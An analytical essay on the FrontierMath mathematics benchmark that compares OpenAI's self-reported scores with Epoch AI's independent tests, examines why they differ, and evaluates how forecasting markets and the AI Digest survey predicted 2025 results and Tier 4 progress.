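A company can benefit from a test without training on it, by trying many model versions and training methods during development and keeping those that score best. The verbal agreement, as Besiroglu described it, prohibited only training on the problems.

*Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a LessWrong post, is mainly concerned that access to the problems could help OpenAI develop its models. It gives the example of a process reward model, an AI system that grades each step of another model's reasoning. Developers need difficult problems with reliable solutions to check those grades, and FrontierMath would be excellent for that. In the replies, a sceptic asked why this was such an advantage when, with a little more time, OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write its own problems. The author answered that OpenAI might otherwise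 have had to test on problems from its own training data, which would work less well.

The sceptic is right that OpenAI could afford to write an equivalent set. Such a set would give it practice on the type of problem in the benchmark, but wouldn't distort the score on these problems.

McAleese said that OpenAI looked at o3's FrontierMath results only after it had picked the version to announce. The dates make this plausible, since Epoch's contributors were still writing problems in the autumn of 2024 and OpenAI announced o3 in December. His statement covers only o1 and o3. OpenAI has had the problems throughout the development of every model since, so the dates are no similar reason for confidence about GPT-5 or its successors.

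If OpenAI had ten equally capable versions of o3 in December 2024 and announced the one with the highest score, the choice could have inflated the result slightly. On 180 problems, a score near 25% has a standard error of at most 3.2 percentage points, and the best of ten such scores is on average about one and a half standard errors above the true rate. By this rough calculation, choosing the highest score would add at most about five points on average. That could raise a score from 20% to 25%, but it could not explain most of the rise from 2%.

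OpenAI could raise the score further by using it to guide research for months, and the holdout set would probably not reveal this. Suppose its researchers had used the 237 problems to find training methods that suit long calculations with a single numerical answer. Those methods would help just as much on the 53 held-out problems, which are of the same kind. The model would have become better at FrontierMath, though perhaps not at mathematics in general. Anyone forecasting only the score therefore has one more reason to expect it to rise quickly.

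### Choosing which results to publish

OpenAI was also the only company that could run the whole benchmark in private and then decide whether to announce the result. Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's own tests of o3 and o3-mini. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many settings it tried before presenting o3's score of 25.2%, or whether it would have announced a much lower score. Marcus's harshest criticism, which Meyer used for his headline, was about this public presentation. He thought OpenAI had arranged it to make the company look closer to human-level AI than it was.

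Holding out problems doesn't stop a company from choosing its best result to report. It helps to have someone else run the test and publish the result, whatever it is. The contract allowed this from the start, since Epoch could evaluate any model without asking OpenAI. The April result for o3 was the first prominent case in which Epoch's figure differed from OpenAI's.

Epoch has since evaluated models under several other arrangements. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI carried out 16 runs and Epoch graded them, which prevents a company from grading its own model but lets it control the test conditions. Epoch ran the GPT-5.4 tests itself, with access to the model before its release. Elon Musk's company xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4, which scored 2% on Tier 4. Epoch disclosed the payment alongside the results and said that it had signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes all results "regardless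 of performance".

Google accepted the strictest conditions for testing its AI co-mathematician, a system of cooperating AI agents built to assist researchers. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch's staff entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers themselves, while the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%), a record. The blind test removes the doubts about access, but the system had no token limit, so its score may not be comparable with those of models that Epoch ran on a fixed budget.

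## Company scores against Epoch's scores for o3 and o3-mini

Epoch published its own test results for o3 on 18 April 2025, two days after OpenAI released the model. o3 solved about 10% of the problems, compared with the 25.2% that OpenAI had announced in December. The gap was wider for o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. OpenAI (2025) reported that it solved over 32% of the problems, but Epoch's figure was 11%.

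| Model | Tester | Date | Score | Problems | Known conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (preview) | OpenAI | 20 December 2024 | 25.2% | probably 180 | "aggressive" computing |
| o3 (released) | Epoch | 18 April 2025 | about 10% | 290 | Python, limited tokens |
| o3-mini (high effort) | OpenAI | 31 January 2025 | over 32% | probably 180 | Python, first attempt |
| o3-mini (high effort) | Epoch | early 2025 | 11% | 290 | Python, limited tokens |

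The gaps are too large for chance to explain. By the usual formula for sampling error, the o3 gap is about four standard errors and the o3-mini gap is more than five. Although their scores differed, the two testers ranked the models in the same order. TechRepublic's account of Epoch's April results also puts o3-mini slightly ahead of o3.

### Possible causes

Epoch AI, which had no part in OpenAI's tests, says the difference "might" be due to OpenAI using a more powerful scaffold, more computing or a different set of problems. For o3, another possible explanation is that the two organisations tested different models.

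OpenAI has confirmed that the o3 it released differs from the December version. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the two versions differently. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, tested both. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released model did significantly worse on the foundation's puzzles.

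The change of version between o3's preview and its release probably explains little of the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's FrontierMath scores. In Epoch's test, the released model scored at least as high as the lower of the preview's two December scores, so the preview was far ahead only in the setting that used heavy computing. For o3-mini, the gap was larger than for o3, even though OpenAI published the 32% score on the day it released the model and mentioned no separate version.

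The different problems explain a few points at most. Epoch's later set had a larger share of Tier 3 problems. Multiplying each tier's share of that set by the success rate that Glazer's breakdown implied for o3 gives an expected score of

0.2 × 40% + 0.4 × 25% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%,

or about three points lower than on the old one. The effect on o3-mini would be smaller still. OpenAI reported that it solved more than 28% of Tier 3, so it must have solved about 33% of the rest, and the later mix would have lowered its score by only about one point.

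The added problems may also have been harder than older ones in the same tier, but that could lower scores only by a limited amount. If the 290 problems include nearly all of the earlier 180, a model that solved 58 of the 180 (32%) and none of the 110 additions would still score 20%. The same calculation for o3 gives about 16%. Epoch's results were well below both figures.

Training on leaked answers is an even weaker explanation for the gap between the scores, though it may be a reason to distrust OpenAI's scores in general. Memorised answers could have raised the model's score in both OpenAI's and Epoch's tests, so memorisation alone wouldn't make the scores differ.

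Access to Python does not by itself explain why OpenAI's score for o3-mini was higher than Epoch's. Epoch's scaffold also provides Python, and o3-mini scored only 11% with it. In OpenAI's tests, the model scored 32% when prompted to use Python, while OpenAI's chart of results without tools showed no more than 10% with one try and 20% with eight. If Python was important to OpenAI's result, it was important in combination with something that Epoch's setup lacked.

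The best-documented difference is that OpenAI's runs used more computing than Epoch AI's. OpenAI called its o3 settings aggressive, and Glazer described the model's reasoning in the high-scoring o3-mini run as extremely long. It is less clear how much the extra computing could have raised the scores. Epoch AI's experiments with GPT-5 suggest that raising the token limit for a single attempt has little effect, since ten times as many tokens added about four points.

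Many parallel attempts could add much more. With GPT-5's 32 runs, a method that always recognised a right answer when one appeared would have gained 17 points over a single attempt. Real methods, such as submitting the most common answer, would gain less. OpenAI's phrase "on the first attempt" rules out grading several answers and counting the best, but it doesn't rule out generating several answers and submitting the one chosen by a vote. Glazer mentioned voting only as a possibility, and OpenAI has not said whether it used voting.

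OpenAI's announcement of o3-mini also gives the model's scores with two scaffolds on a different benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. o3-mini solved 39% of the tasks with an open-source scaffold and 61% with OpenAI's internal one. The 22-point difference is about the same size as the FrontierMath gap, but it doesn't separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of more computing. OpenAI built its internal scaffold to get the most out of the model, and a scaffold that makes a model check its work also makes it use more tokens.

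Most of both gaps therefore probably came from scaffold and computing power together. The score reported for o3-mini is still a little odd, because OpenAI's best model only matched it six months later. According to the software company Runbear, the Pro version of GPT-5 scored 32.1% using Python when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025.

OpenAI may have stopped using such heavy settings for its launch figures. Runbear reports a score of 27.4% for ChatGPT Agent, which matches the average of about 27% on Epoch's 290 problems in the runs that Epoch graded. By mid-2025, then, at least one of OpenAI's published scores was directly comparable with Epoch's. Or the January figure, which OpenAI called provisional, may have been too high.

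### When Epoch's scores passed 30%

Manifold's market on a score above 30% before 2026 paid out the same day, based on that provisional figure. If OpenAI used the set of 180 problems, "over 32%" means at least 58 correct answers. The market required 55, so a small correction would have reversed the result.

The resolution was still a fair reading of the rules. The Manifold market covered "any fully-automated computer method" and let its creator reject invalid results, but the only example in the rules was obvious cheating, such as training on the test. The rules didn't limit computing power or require anyone outside the company to repeat the test.

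If the rule had accepted only Epoch's scores, traders would have waited until the autumn. A score above 30% requires at least 88 correct answers on 290 problems. Epoch's August score for GPT-5 was 24.8%, or 72 correct answers, according to AI World's *GPT-5 leads in key math reasoning benchmarks* (2025). On 17 October, Epoch said the best score it had seen on a single run was 29%. GPT-5 had reached that level with the larger token budget, answering 85 problems correctly, three fewer than required. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had also scored 29% in a test that Google commissioned, which Epoch describes in *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*.

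Whether GPT-5 fell short of 30% depends on how repeated runs are treated. Its score varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, or four problems. If it averaged 85 correct answers, roughly one run in four would have produced 88 or more, and Epoch made 32 runs. Some of them almost certainly passed 30%, so Epoch's 29% seems to be a typical score rather than the highest. A rule that accepts only Epoch's results would have to specify whether the typical or the highest score counts.

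Epoch raised its standard token budget on 13 November and reran several of the strongest recent models, which may have settled the question. GPT-5 at its high setting had scored 27% with the smaller budget, and a gain like the one at the medium setting would have raised its score to about 31%.

Gemini 3 Pro passed the threshold beyond doubt. Google released it on 18 November, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*, and it scored 38% in Epoch's test. That means it answered at least 109 problems correctly, at least 21 more than the threshold, even though Epoch had marked ten problems wrong because of repeated connection errors.

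Epoch's scores passed 30% about nine and a half months after OpenAI's did. The market would have resolved Yes under either rule because its deadline was the end of the year. With a deadline of 1 July, it would have resolved Yes on OpenAI's scores and No on Epoch's. The choice of source also matters to anyone forecasting the date of a FrontierMath milestone, because nine months is a large error when scores go from 2% to 40.7% in little more than a year.

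### The argument over whose score counts

After GPT-5's release, two Manifold traders, bens and Bayesian, argued about this under a second Manifold market on the best score of 2025. bens wanted to know why Manifold had already paid out the top range of an earlier version, 30% and above, based on OpenAI's score of 32%.

Bayesian, who had also created the 30% market, answered that the source for both versions was AI Digest and not Epoch's leaderboard. AI Digest's rules allowed any scaffold, within a limit on cost, so Bayesian saw no reason to exclude OpenAI's result. But AI Digest hadn't confirmed that it would count the 32%. If it refused, Bayesian said, Manifold would probably have to reverse the earlier payout. (The final 40.7% later fell in the same range, so nobody had to.)

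bens thought that a company's own score was no basis for a resolution at all. Companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate, and they can do it by publishing only their good results or by testing repeatedly and keeping the best run. He also had an objection that would apply to an entirely honest company. A benchmark score, he argued, is useful only for comparing models, so it means nothing unless every model takes the test under the same conditions. He imagined taking the SAT, the American college admissions test, with unlimited time and internet access, then discarding the nine worst of ten results. Nobody would compare his score with anyone else's.

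Bayesian replied that this example mixed up two practices. Bayesian considered it malpractice to discard bad results after seeing the marks, but not to let a system think for a very long time, compare its own attempts and then submit one answer, because the system never sees the answer key. Bayesian was about 95% sure that OpenAI had obtained the 32% honestly. Bayesian also argued that the whole AI system ultimately matters, because if a better scaffold makes the same model a hundred times more useful, a comparison of bare models misses the improvement.

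The two also disagreed about how often companies inflate their scores. Epoch AI had compared developers' own results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with its own tests, and found that most agreed closely. bens objected that GPQA is so easy for outsiders to check that a company would be foolish to cheat on it. The FrontierMath scores for o3-mini give this objection some support, since they differ by a factor of three, but the conditions also differed, so the gap is not evidence of dishonesty. Glazer had read the working from OpenAI's run, so the company clearly hadn't invented the run, but he could not tell how many other runs OpenAI had made.

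bens went too far in calling scores under unequal conditions meaningless. FrontierMath's answers are very hard to guess. If an automated system finds 58 of them without help, it has done something that no system could do a year earlier, no matter what other models score under other conditions. A market about "any fully-automated computer method" is asking whether such a system exists. For that question Bayesian was right, and OpenAI's figure was the relevant one, provided it was accurate.

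The case for testing models under the same conditions is much stronger when a question is meant to measure progress. Poiroux's complaint about the o3 comparison applies here too, because the rise from 2% to 32% reflects a large increase in spending as well as any improvement in the models. Epoch's 11% for o3-mini is a better guide to how much the models had improved in those months, although Epoch had also raised its limit by then.

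Epoch's scores don't fully meet bens's standard either. Epoch has raised its token limit a hundredfold since the first tests, so a score can rise without any change to the model. Some systems also don't fit its usual procedure. For example, Epoch entered Deep Think's problems by hand and relied on OpenAI to run ChatGPT Agent. Forecasters answering a question that relies on Epoch's leaderboard therefore also have to predict how Epoch will test the models.

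Bayesian's argument from usefulness has a different weakness. A system is useful to people who can get access to it, and Glazer was fairly sure that the public couldn't get OpenAI's level of performance out of o3-mini. In January 2025, the 32% described what OpenAI could do in its own laboratory. By November, ordinary customers could buy a model that scored above 30% in Epoch's test. For these two results, the company's score showed what the public would have about nine months later. That makes it valuable to a forecaster, but it didn't measure what people could do with AI at the time.

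### A market without a chosen source

Bayesian was less decided when judging one of their own markets, on what would be true of the leading FrontierMath system at the end of the year. Its options included which company had developed the system. In November 2025, Bayesian still hadn't chosen a source for the market. Another trader, Timothy Johnson, had assumed that all of Bayesian's markets used the highest reported score, but Bayesian didn't commit to that and hoped the two sources would agree.

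The omission mattered at the time because OpenAI led by companies' reported scores, with GPT-5 Pro's 32.1%, but was level with Google at 29% by Epoch's. So a trader who bet on Google in early November was betting partly on which source Bayesian would choose.

By the deadline, Epoch's own results also favoured OpenAI. Manifold resolved that the leading system came from OpenAI and belonged to its GPT series, and resolved No for Google DeepMind. The highest score Epoch recorded that year, the 40.7% it used to score the forecasts, corresponds to 118 correct answers, at most nine more than Gemini 3 Pro's total. Gemini lost ten problems to connection errors and would probably have solved about four of them, which would have roughly halved OpenAI's lead without changing the resolution.

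## The AI Digest survey for the end of 2025

The FrontierMath question in AI Digest's survey of forecasters also resolved to Epoch's 40.7%. The median forecast, 40%, was close, and Epoch AI called it very good. But it combined forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3, which were mostly far too low, with forecasts made afterwards, which were mostly too high.

### The respondents

Binksmith and colleagues ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Filtering the data left 421 respondents, of whom 353 answered the FrontierMath question. AI Digest advertised the survey on Twitter, through its mailing list and among the organisers' contacts. Some respondents may also have come to the survey through prominent people in AI who made their own forecasts public, among them Peter Wildeford, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt.

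Most respondents were early in their careers and expected AI to advance quickly. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction, above 10%.

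The respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts for FrontierMath than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the survey's five benchmark questions. Those who gave later dates did slightly better, though chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.39). A person can expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level machines are far off, if they believe that benchmarks reveal little about real work.

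### Rules written for a human comparison

Respondents predicted the best performance by any AI system within "realistic deployment constraints". The rules, which Manifold copied for its own market, allowed any tools and any scaffold on two conditions. First, the system could have no systematic unfair advantage over people, such as internet access that they lacked or several graded answers where they had one, so pass@k was ruled out. Second, the computing for a task could cost no more than paying a person to do it equally well. If contamination had substantially raised a score, the organisers would adjust or disqualify it.

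Both conditions depend on knowing how well people do on the benchmark, but the organisers had no human score for FrontierMath. Under "Human Performance" they wrote only that three Fields medallists and an IMO coach had found the problems exceptionally challenging. A judge applying the cost rule would therefore have to guess what share of the problems people could solve and how long it would take them.

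Eli Lifland was the judge, and Manifold left the decision entirely to him and AI Digest. He told Manifold's traders that a majority vote among a model's own answers was fair, as long as the computing cost no more than a human would, because people can also try several methods before they answer. He said he would use the original problem set if Epoch later added harder problems. Because Lifland also chose the method for scoring the forecasts, he kept his own name off the leaderboard, as he explained in the AI Futures Project's announcement of the next survey.

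### Why the survey listed o3 at 24%

Soon after the o3 announcement, a Manifold trader named Eric Neyman asked Lifland how he would resolve the question if it closed at the end of 2024. Neyman pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew what the 25% score had cost, and perhaps nobody ever would. He asked whether $100,000 or $500,000 would count as competitive with human wages. He guessed that only the dark bar on OpenAI's chart would qualify, which meant a result between 5% and 10%.

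Lifland replied with a calculation he described as a low-confidence guess. He based o3's costs on ARC-AGI, where running the model had cost about $20 per puzzle at its low setting and $3,500 at its high one. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch had indicated on Twitter that spending on FrontierMath was of a similar order. Lifland matched the low setting to the 8% score and the high setting to the 25% score, but raised the high figure to $10,000 because FrontierMath problems are harder than the puzzles.

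He asked what budget per problem people would need to reach the same scores. He guessed $200 for 8%, or about four hours of a graduate student's time, and $1,000 for 25%, or about three days. Both work out to $40 to $50 an hour if a day is eight hours.

On these numbers o3 cost a tenth as much as people at 8% and ten times as much at 25%. The highest score that the rule allowed was the one at which the two costs were equal. To find it, Lifland assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of cost, so that each doubling of the budget adds the same number of points. With a cost of c dollars per problem, the two lines are

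AI: score = 8 + 17 × log(c/20) / log(10,000/20)

People: score = 8 + 17 × log(c/200) / log(1,000/200).

They cross at a cost of about $447. At that point each fraction equals one half, so the score is 8 + 8.5, or 16.5%. Lifland put the score at roughly 16%.

Lifland soon revised the AI costs. He decided that Besiroglu had probably meant that the total bills for the two benchmarks were similar, rather than the costs per problem. Dividing the ARC-AGI totals of about $2,000 and $350,000 by some 300 problems gives the $7 and $1,200 per problem that he now used, without adjusting for difficulty. On these figures, o3 cost only a fifth more than people at a score of 25%. The new lines cross at about $920 per problem and a score of 24%, so the survey listed o3 at 24% rather than 25.2%, with an asterisk for the uncertainty over cost. This also answered Neyman's question, since $920 on each of 300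 problems is about $275,000.

The 24% is an estimate of what o3 would have scored in a run that OpenAI never reported, on a budget between the two shown on OpenAI's chart. The table shows Lifland's two versions of the estimate and how the result changes under two other assumptions.

| Assumptions | AI cost at 8% and 25% | Human cost at 8% and 25% | Highest score allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland's first estimate | $20 and $10,000 | $200 and $1,000 | 16.5% |
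| Lifland's revised estimate | $7 and $1,200 | $200 and $1,000 | 24% |
| Revised totals, spread over 180 problems | $11 and $1,900 | $200 and $1,000 | 22% |
| Revised estimate, with people ten times cheaper | $7 and $1,200 | $20 and $100 | 13% |

The third row is probably more accurate than the second, because OpenAI's early tests seem to have used the 180-problem version, but the two rows differ by only two points. The human costs could matter much more, and Epoch AI's later competition at MIT gives a rough check on them. Epoch AI put the teams' performance at around 20–30% after four and a half hours on 23 problems. A team of five would have spent about one person-hour per problem, or roughly $45 at Lifland's rates. On his line for people, a 20% score costs about $620.

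The comparison is loose because the competition had a different mix of difficulty from the full benchmark, and its specialists could have charged more than graduate students. It still suggests that Lifland overestimated the cost of human work, perhaps by a factor of ten, and so credited o3 with too high a score. A stricter estimate would have given later respondents a starting point of about 13%, and some of them would presumably have forecast lower scores.

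### Two medians, about 10% and about 50%

For the first three weeks, the best score that respondents could find in the survey was 2%. After the announcement they found 24% there.

Epoch AI describes the median forecast before o3 as "around 30% below" the final result of 40.7% and the median afterwards as "around 10% too high". Epoch must mean percentage points, which puts the medians at about 10% and 50%. If the figures were proportions, the earlier median would be about 28%, but Binksmith and colleagues wrote that o3's 24% had already exceeded it.

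The combined median of 40% depended on how many people answered in each period, and it was not the typical forecast in either group. The AI Futures Project counts 138 people on the survey's leaderboard who forecast before o3 and 275 who forecast after it. If nearly everyone in the earlier group forecast below 40%, about a quarter of the later group must have done so too, to make up half of the total. The published median would have been about 10% if AI Digest had closed the survey on 19 December, and about 50% if it had opened the survey the next day.

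So the closeness of 40% to 40.7% was largely luck. It is also closer than a single run of the benchmark can measure.

The respondents' reaction to o3 is better evidence of skill. The group's forecast was 40 points higher after o3 than before it, when a rise of 30 would have been exactly right, so the error shrank from 30 points to 10. Mostly different people answered before and after o3, so this compares two groups rather than showing individuals changing their minds. Answering late was an advantage across the whole survey. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st overall and eighth among those who had forecast before o3, so only eight of the top 41 came from that earlier group, which made up a third of the leaderboard.

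For FrontierMath, 132 respondents gave valid 80% credible intervals, and the result fell inside 101 of them, or 76.5%. That is close to the 80% expected of well-calibrated forecasters, but all the intervals were about the same event, so they don't amount to 132 separate tests. The share containing the result depends heavily on where that one result lands. This one landed in the middle of the group's forecasts, where the most intervals overlap. A result of 20% or 70% would probably have fallen inside far fewer of them. Many of the 31 misses presumably came from people who had answered when the best score was 2% and whose ranges ended well below 40%.

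### The model behind the 40.7%

The winning model was almost certainly GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025, less than three weeks before the deadline. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported that the "Thinking" version solved 40.3% of Tiers 1–3 with Python and maximum reasoning effort. Its predecessor, GPT-5.1, had solved 31.0%.

Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), which republishes Epoch's results, includes GPT-5.2 at four levels of reasoning effort. Epoch tested these models on the 290 private problems, where 40.7% is 118 correct answers and 40.3% is 117. In a brief news item, *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 hits 40% score, dominates FrontierMath rankings*, Smith reported scores above 40% for the two highest effort levels. It's less clear which of the two solved one more problem.

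Epoch AI's analysis of the survey mentions no cost calculation for this score, but the model clearly cost less than people would have. OpenAI charged $14 for a million tokens of GPT-5.2's output and less for input. Epoch AI's limit of a million tokens per problem covers both input and output, so an attempt could cost at most about $14 and the whole set about $4,000. If Lifland's line for human costs continues upwards, a human score of 40.7% would cost about $4,400 per problem. Even if he overestimated human costs tenfold, the model was at least thirty times cheaper.

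The cost rule had lowered o3's score by one point and could easily have lowered it by ten. A year later, it had no effect on the best score. o3 had cost an estimated $1,200 per problem to reach 25%, whereas GPT-5.2 scored above 40% at about a hundredth of that cost. Even at GPT-5.2 Pro's price of $168 per million output tokens, a full-length attempt would have cost less than the $200 Lifland thought people would need to score 8%.

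### A starting score from OpenAI and a final score from Epoch

The 24% that respondents saw after o3 came from OpenAI's own test, while the 40.7% came from Epoch's. The rules made AI Digest the judge and didn't limit it to either source, so respondents couldn't have known that the two scores would come from different organizations' tests.

In its analysis, Epoch AI acknowledged the mismatch and noted that its own scores are often somewhat lower. It gave 18.7% as its highest figure for o3, well above the roughly 10% it had reported in April 2025, perhaps because it later used a larger token budget.

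The size of the year's improvement depends on which scores one compares:

| Comparison | Start | End | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's scores throughout | 25.2% | 40.3% | 15 points |
| The survey's starting figure and Epoch's final score | 24% | 40.7% | 17 points |
| Epoch's scores throughout, with its best for o3 | 18.7% | 40.7% | 22 points |
| Epoch's scores throughout, with its first for o3 | about 10% | 40.7% | about 31 points |

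The typical respondent who answered after o3 expected scores to rise about 26 points, from 24% to 50%. That rise was nine or ten points too high by the survey's own figures, but close to Epoch's and possibly too low. Part of the apparent overreaction to o3 may therefore come from a starting figure that was too high for the test used for the final score. OpenAI's scores support the opposite reading, but the company ran o3 with an unusually large amount of computing and may not have done the same with GPT-5.2, which would make the progress between them look smaller than it was.

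The mismatch affects how one judges the forecasters, but it didn't affect the resolution. OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3-mini differed by a factor of three, but their best scores for GPT-5.2 were only one problem apart. OpenAI had apparently moved to the same problems as Epoch by then, since its figures of 40.3% and 31.0% match 117 and 90 correct answers out of 290, and neither matches a whole number out of 180.

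### Metaculus and Manifold on the same question

Metaculus and Manifold both copied the survey's question and let users change their forecasts during the year. The combined forecast on Metaculus fell from 65.7% with 15 forecasters to 42.4% with 22, less than two points above the result. If the later figure dates from the end of the year, it is less impressive than the survey's median, because anyone who had seen Gemini 3 Pro score 38% in November could have guessed a number in the low forties.

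Early in 2025, Manifold replaced its first market with one that split the top range, 30% and above, into smaller ranges. Fourteen people traded on a version with cash prizes, which Manifold closed on 12 February 2025. Far more traded on the play-money version, which had very different odds in late October.

| Best score in 2025 | Cash-prize market, February | Play-money market, late October |
|---|---|---|
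| Below 35% | 6% | 57% |
| 35–40% | 9% | 16% |
| 40–45% | 12% | 9% |
| 45–50% | 15% | 8% |
| 50–65% | 21% | 5% |
| 65–100% | 38% | 5% |

The traders' median was in the mid-fifties in February and below 35% by October. The actual score was between the two, in a range that did not look likely in either set of odds.

A Brier score measures how bad such a forecast is. For each range, one takes the probability that the market gave, subtracts 1 if the result fell in that range and 0 if it didn't, and squares the difference. The sum runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in a wrong range. With 40–45% as the winning range, the October odds score

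0.57² + 0.16² + (0.09 − 1)² + 0.08² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 1.19.

Someone who knew nothing and gave the six ranges equal odds would have scored 0.83, which is better. The February odds score about 1.00, which is also worse than equal odds.

This method treats 35–40% as no closer to the truth than 65–100%. The ranked probability score accounts for distance by adding up the squared errors in the forecast probability that the result falls below each boundary. The October market still does worse than equal odds on this measure, scoring 0.90 against 0.53.

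It is understandable that the forecasters guessed too low. By late October OpenAI's best reported score had barely moved since January, and the best score Epoch had measured was still below 30%. With ten weeks left, the result would stay below 35% if progress continued at the year's slow pace. Then, within a month, Epoch raised its token budget, Google released Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The trader Bayesian had mentioned "a vague intuition" about an end-of-year OpenAI model that used a lot of computing power, but few others seem to have been willing to bet on one.

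Some traders in the market expected far more than 40%. One of them, dreev, relied on Epoch AI's October analysis, which found that all models' runs combined had solved 57% of the problems. Epoch thought the total would probably stay below 70% even with more attempts by the same models. dreev concluded that a single model could arguably reach 70% without new abilities if a company put enough resources into it. Another trader objected that 70% was only an upper bound.

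Even 57% was a poor guide to the survey's question, because it amounts to a very generous form of pass@k, which the rules excluded.

Epoch also tested whether GPT-5 could solve many more problems if given extra attempts. It randomly chose ten problems that the model had failed in all 32 runs and gave it another 100 attempts at each. GPT-5 solved none. This suggests that extra attempts would not solve many of the remaining problems, but ten is a small sample. If a quarter of the unsolved problems had been solvable with that many attempts, a random sample of ten would still have included none of them about one time in eighteen.

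The pooled results seem more useful for predicting what a better model might do next. GPT-5 had solved 46% of the problems at least once in 32 runs but only 29% in a typical run. Two months later, GPT-5.2 reached 40.7% with one answer per problem. It could have made much of that gain by reliably solving problems that GPT-5 had solved only occasionally, without solving many new ones.

### An Epoch researcher's forecast of over 50%

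The researcher who wrote up the survey for Epoch AI had made a worse forecast than its respondents. In May 2025 he expected the best score to "clearly exceed 50%" by the end of the year, and he still thinks even 75% wasn't an unreasonable forecast at the time. Only a quarter of the original problems were at research level, so if models could soon solve most of the graduate-level problems, they would score close to 75%. Simulations based on the little data then available also pointed to high scores.

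He now thinks he made two mistakes. One was assuming that models progress through the tiers in order. The tiers don't cleanly separate the problems AI can solve from those it can't, partly because models sometimes solve hard problems by guessing. There was already evidence of this in Glazer's December 2024 breakdown of the solved problems.

The arithmetic was also out of date. Tiers 1 and 2 had made up only 60% of the problems since February 2025, so a model that solved "most of the graduate-level problems" and nothing in Tier 3 would have scored closer to 50%.

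He says his other mistake was reading too much into o3's jump from 2% to about 25% so soon after the benchmark's release. Epoch's own test in April had put the released o3 at about 10%, so by May he had a reason for caution that most survey respondents had lacked. Exceeding 50% from there required roughly a fivefold increase in eight months.

He may be judging himself too harshly about the models' ability, since errors in the problems also lowered the 2025 scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* now lists a score of 67% for the model, apparently on the corrected Tiers 1–3.

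## Tier 4 and the question of which problems count

The 40.7% score used to resolve AI Digest's question for 2025 was on Tiers 1–3. In July 2025, Epoch added the harder Tier 4, on which it reports that the year's best score was 19%. After that, anyone resolving a question about "FrontierMath" had to decide whether the Tier 4 problems counted.

### How Epoch made Tier 4

OpenAI commissioned the harder problems, which Epoch AI disclosed when it clarified who had paid for the base set. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of the base set by April 2025. Elliot Glazer then moved on to problems that would challenge even academic mathematicians. Authors earned $7,500 for each problem o4-mini failed to solve, at least seven times the rate for the base set. They could discuss their problems only on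 the messaging app Signal, because a language model might scan ordinary email and learn from it.

Thirty mathematicians met in Berkeley in May 2025 to finish the set. Epoch AI had asked each participant to bring a problem based on a technique from their own research, then work with colleagues to make it resistant to current models. Writing such problems was harder than they expected. Ken Ono, a number theorist, gave o4-mini what he considered a good PhD-level question, and it read the literature, tried a simpler version and solved the full problem in about ten minutes. By the end of the weekend, the group had found ten problems that the model could not solve.

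The answers take much the same form as in Tiers 1–3, though *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay by one of the thirty, describes them as very long numbers. The answer to Ono's public sample problem has about seventy digits. The problems need deeper specialist knowledge than those in Tiers 1–3. Epoch described them as short research projects, some of which AI might not solve "for decades" (quoted in *AI co-mathematician*). About a year later the best models were solving around 90% of the set, so at most a few problems could still take that long.

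Choosing problems because o4-mini had failed them lowered that model's starting score. It was still the best model at launch, solving three of the 48 private problems (6.25%), perhaps because a model that fails a problem once can solve it on another try. Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that most other leading models scored 0%. A forecaster who took 6% as the models' success rate on research-level problems in general would have started from too low a baseline.

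OpenAI can see less of Tier 4 than of the base set, because Epoch withheld even the statements of 20 problems. Epoch was also more open with the contributors this time. On its public page for the Berkeley meeting, it named OpenAI as the funder and said the company would have access to everything except the held-out problems.

### Scores on version 1

The record rose from three correct answers to 23 in ten months. The last column of the table shows how many problems earlier systems had solved between them, at the latest count before each record.

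| Date | System | Correct out of 48 | Who ran the test | Solved by any earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 3 (6.25%) | Epoch | – |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 6 (13%) | Epoch | 8 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 9 (19%) | Epoch | 9 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 (31%) | Epoch, by hand | 13 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 (38%) | Epoch, before release | 17 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 19 (39.6%) | Not stated; OpenAI published it | 20 |
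| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 23 (48%) | Epoch, on Google's system | 22 |

Epoch AI tested models under different conditions. It ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because the model kept timing out in Epoch's scaffold, and it tested GPT-5 Pro both ways. On the website, the models could search the web, which Epoch considers fair because the problems are unpublished and mathematicians look up papers too.

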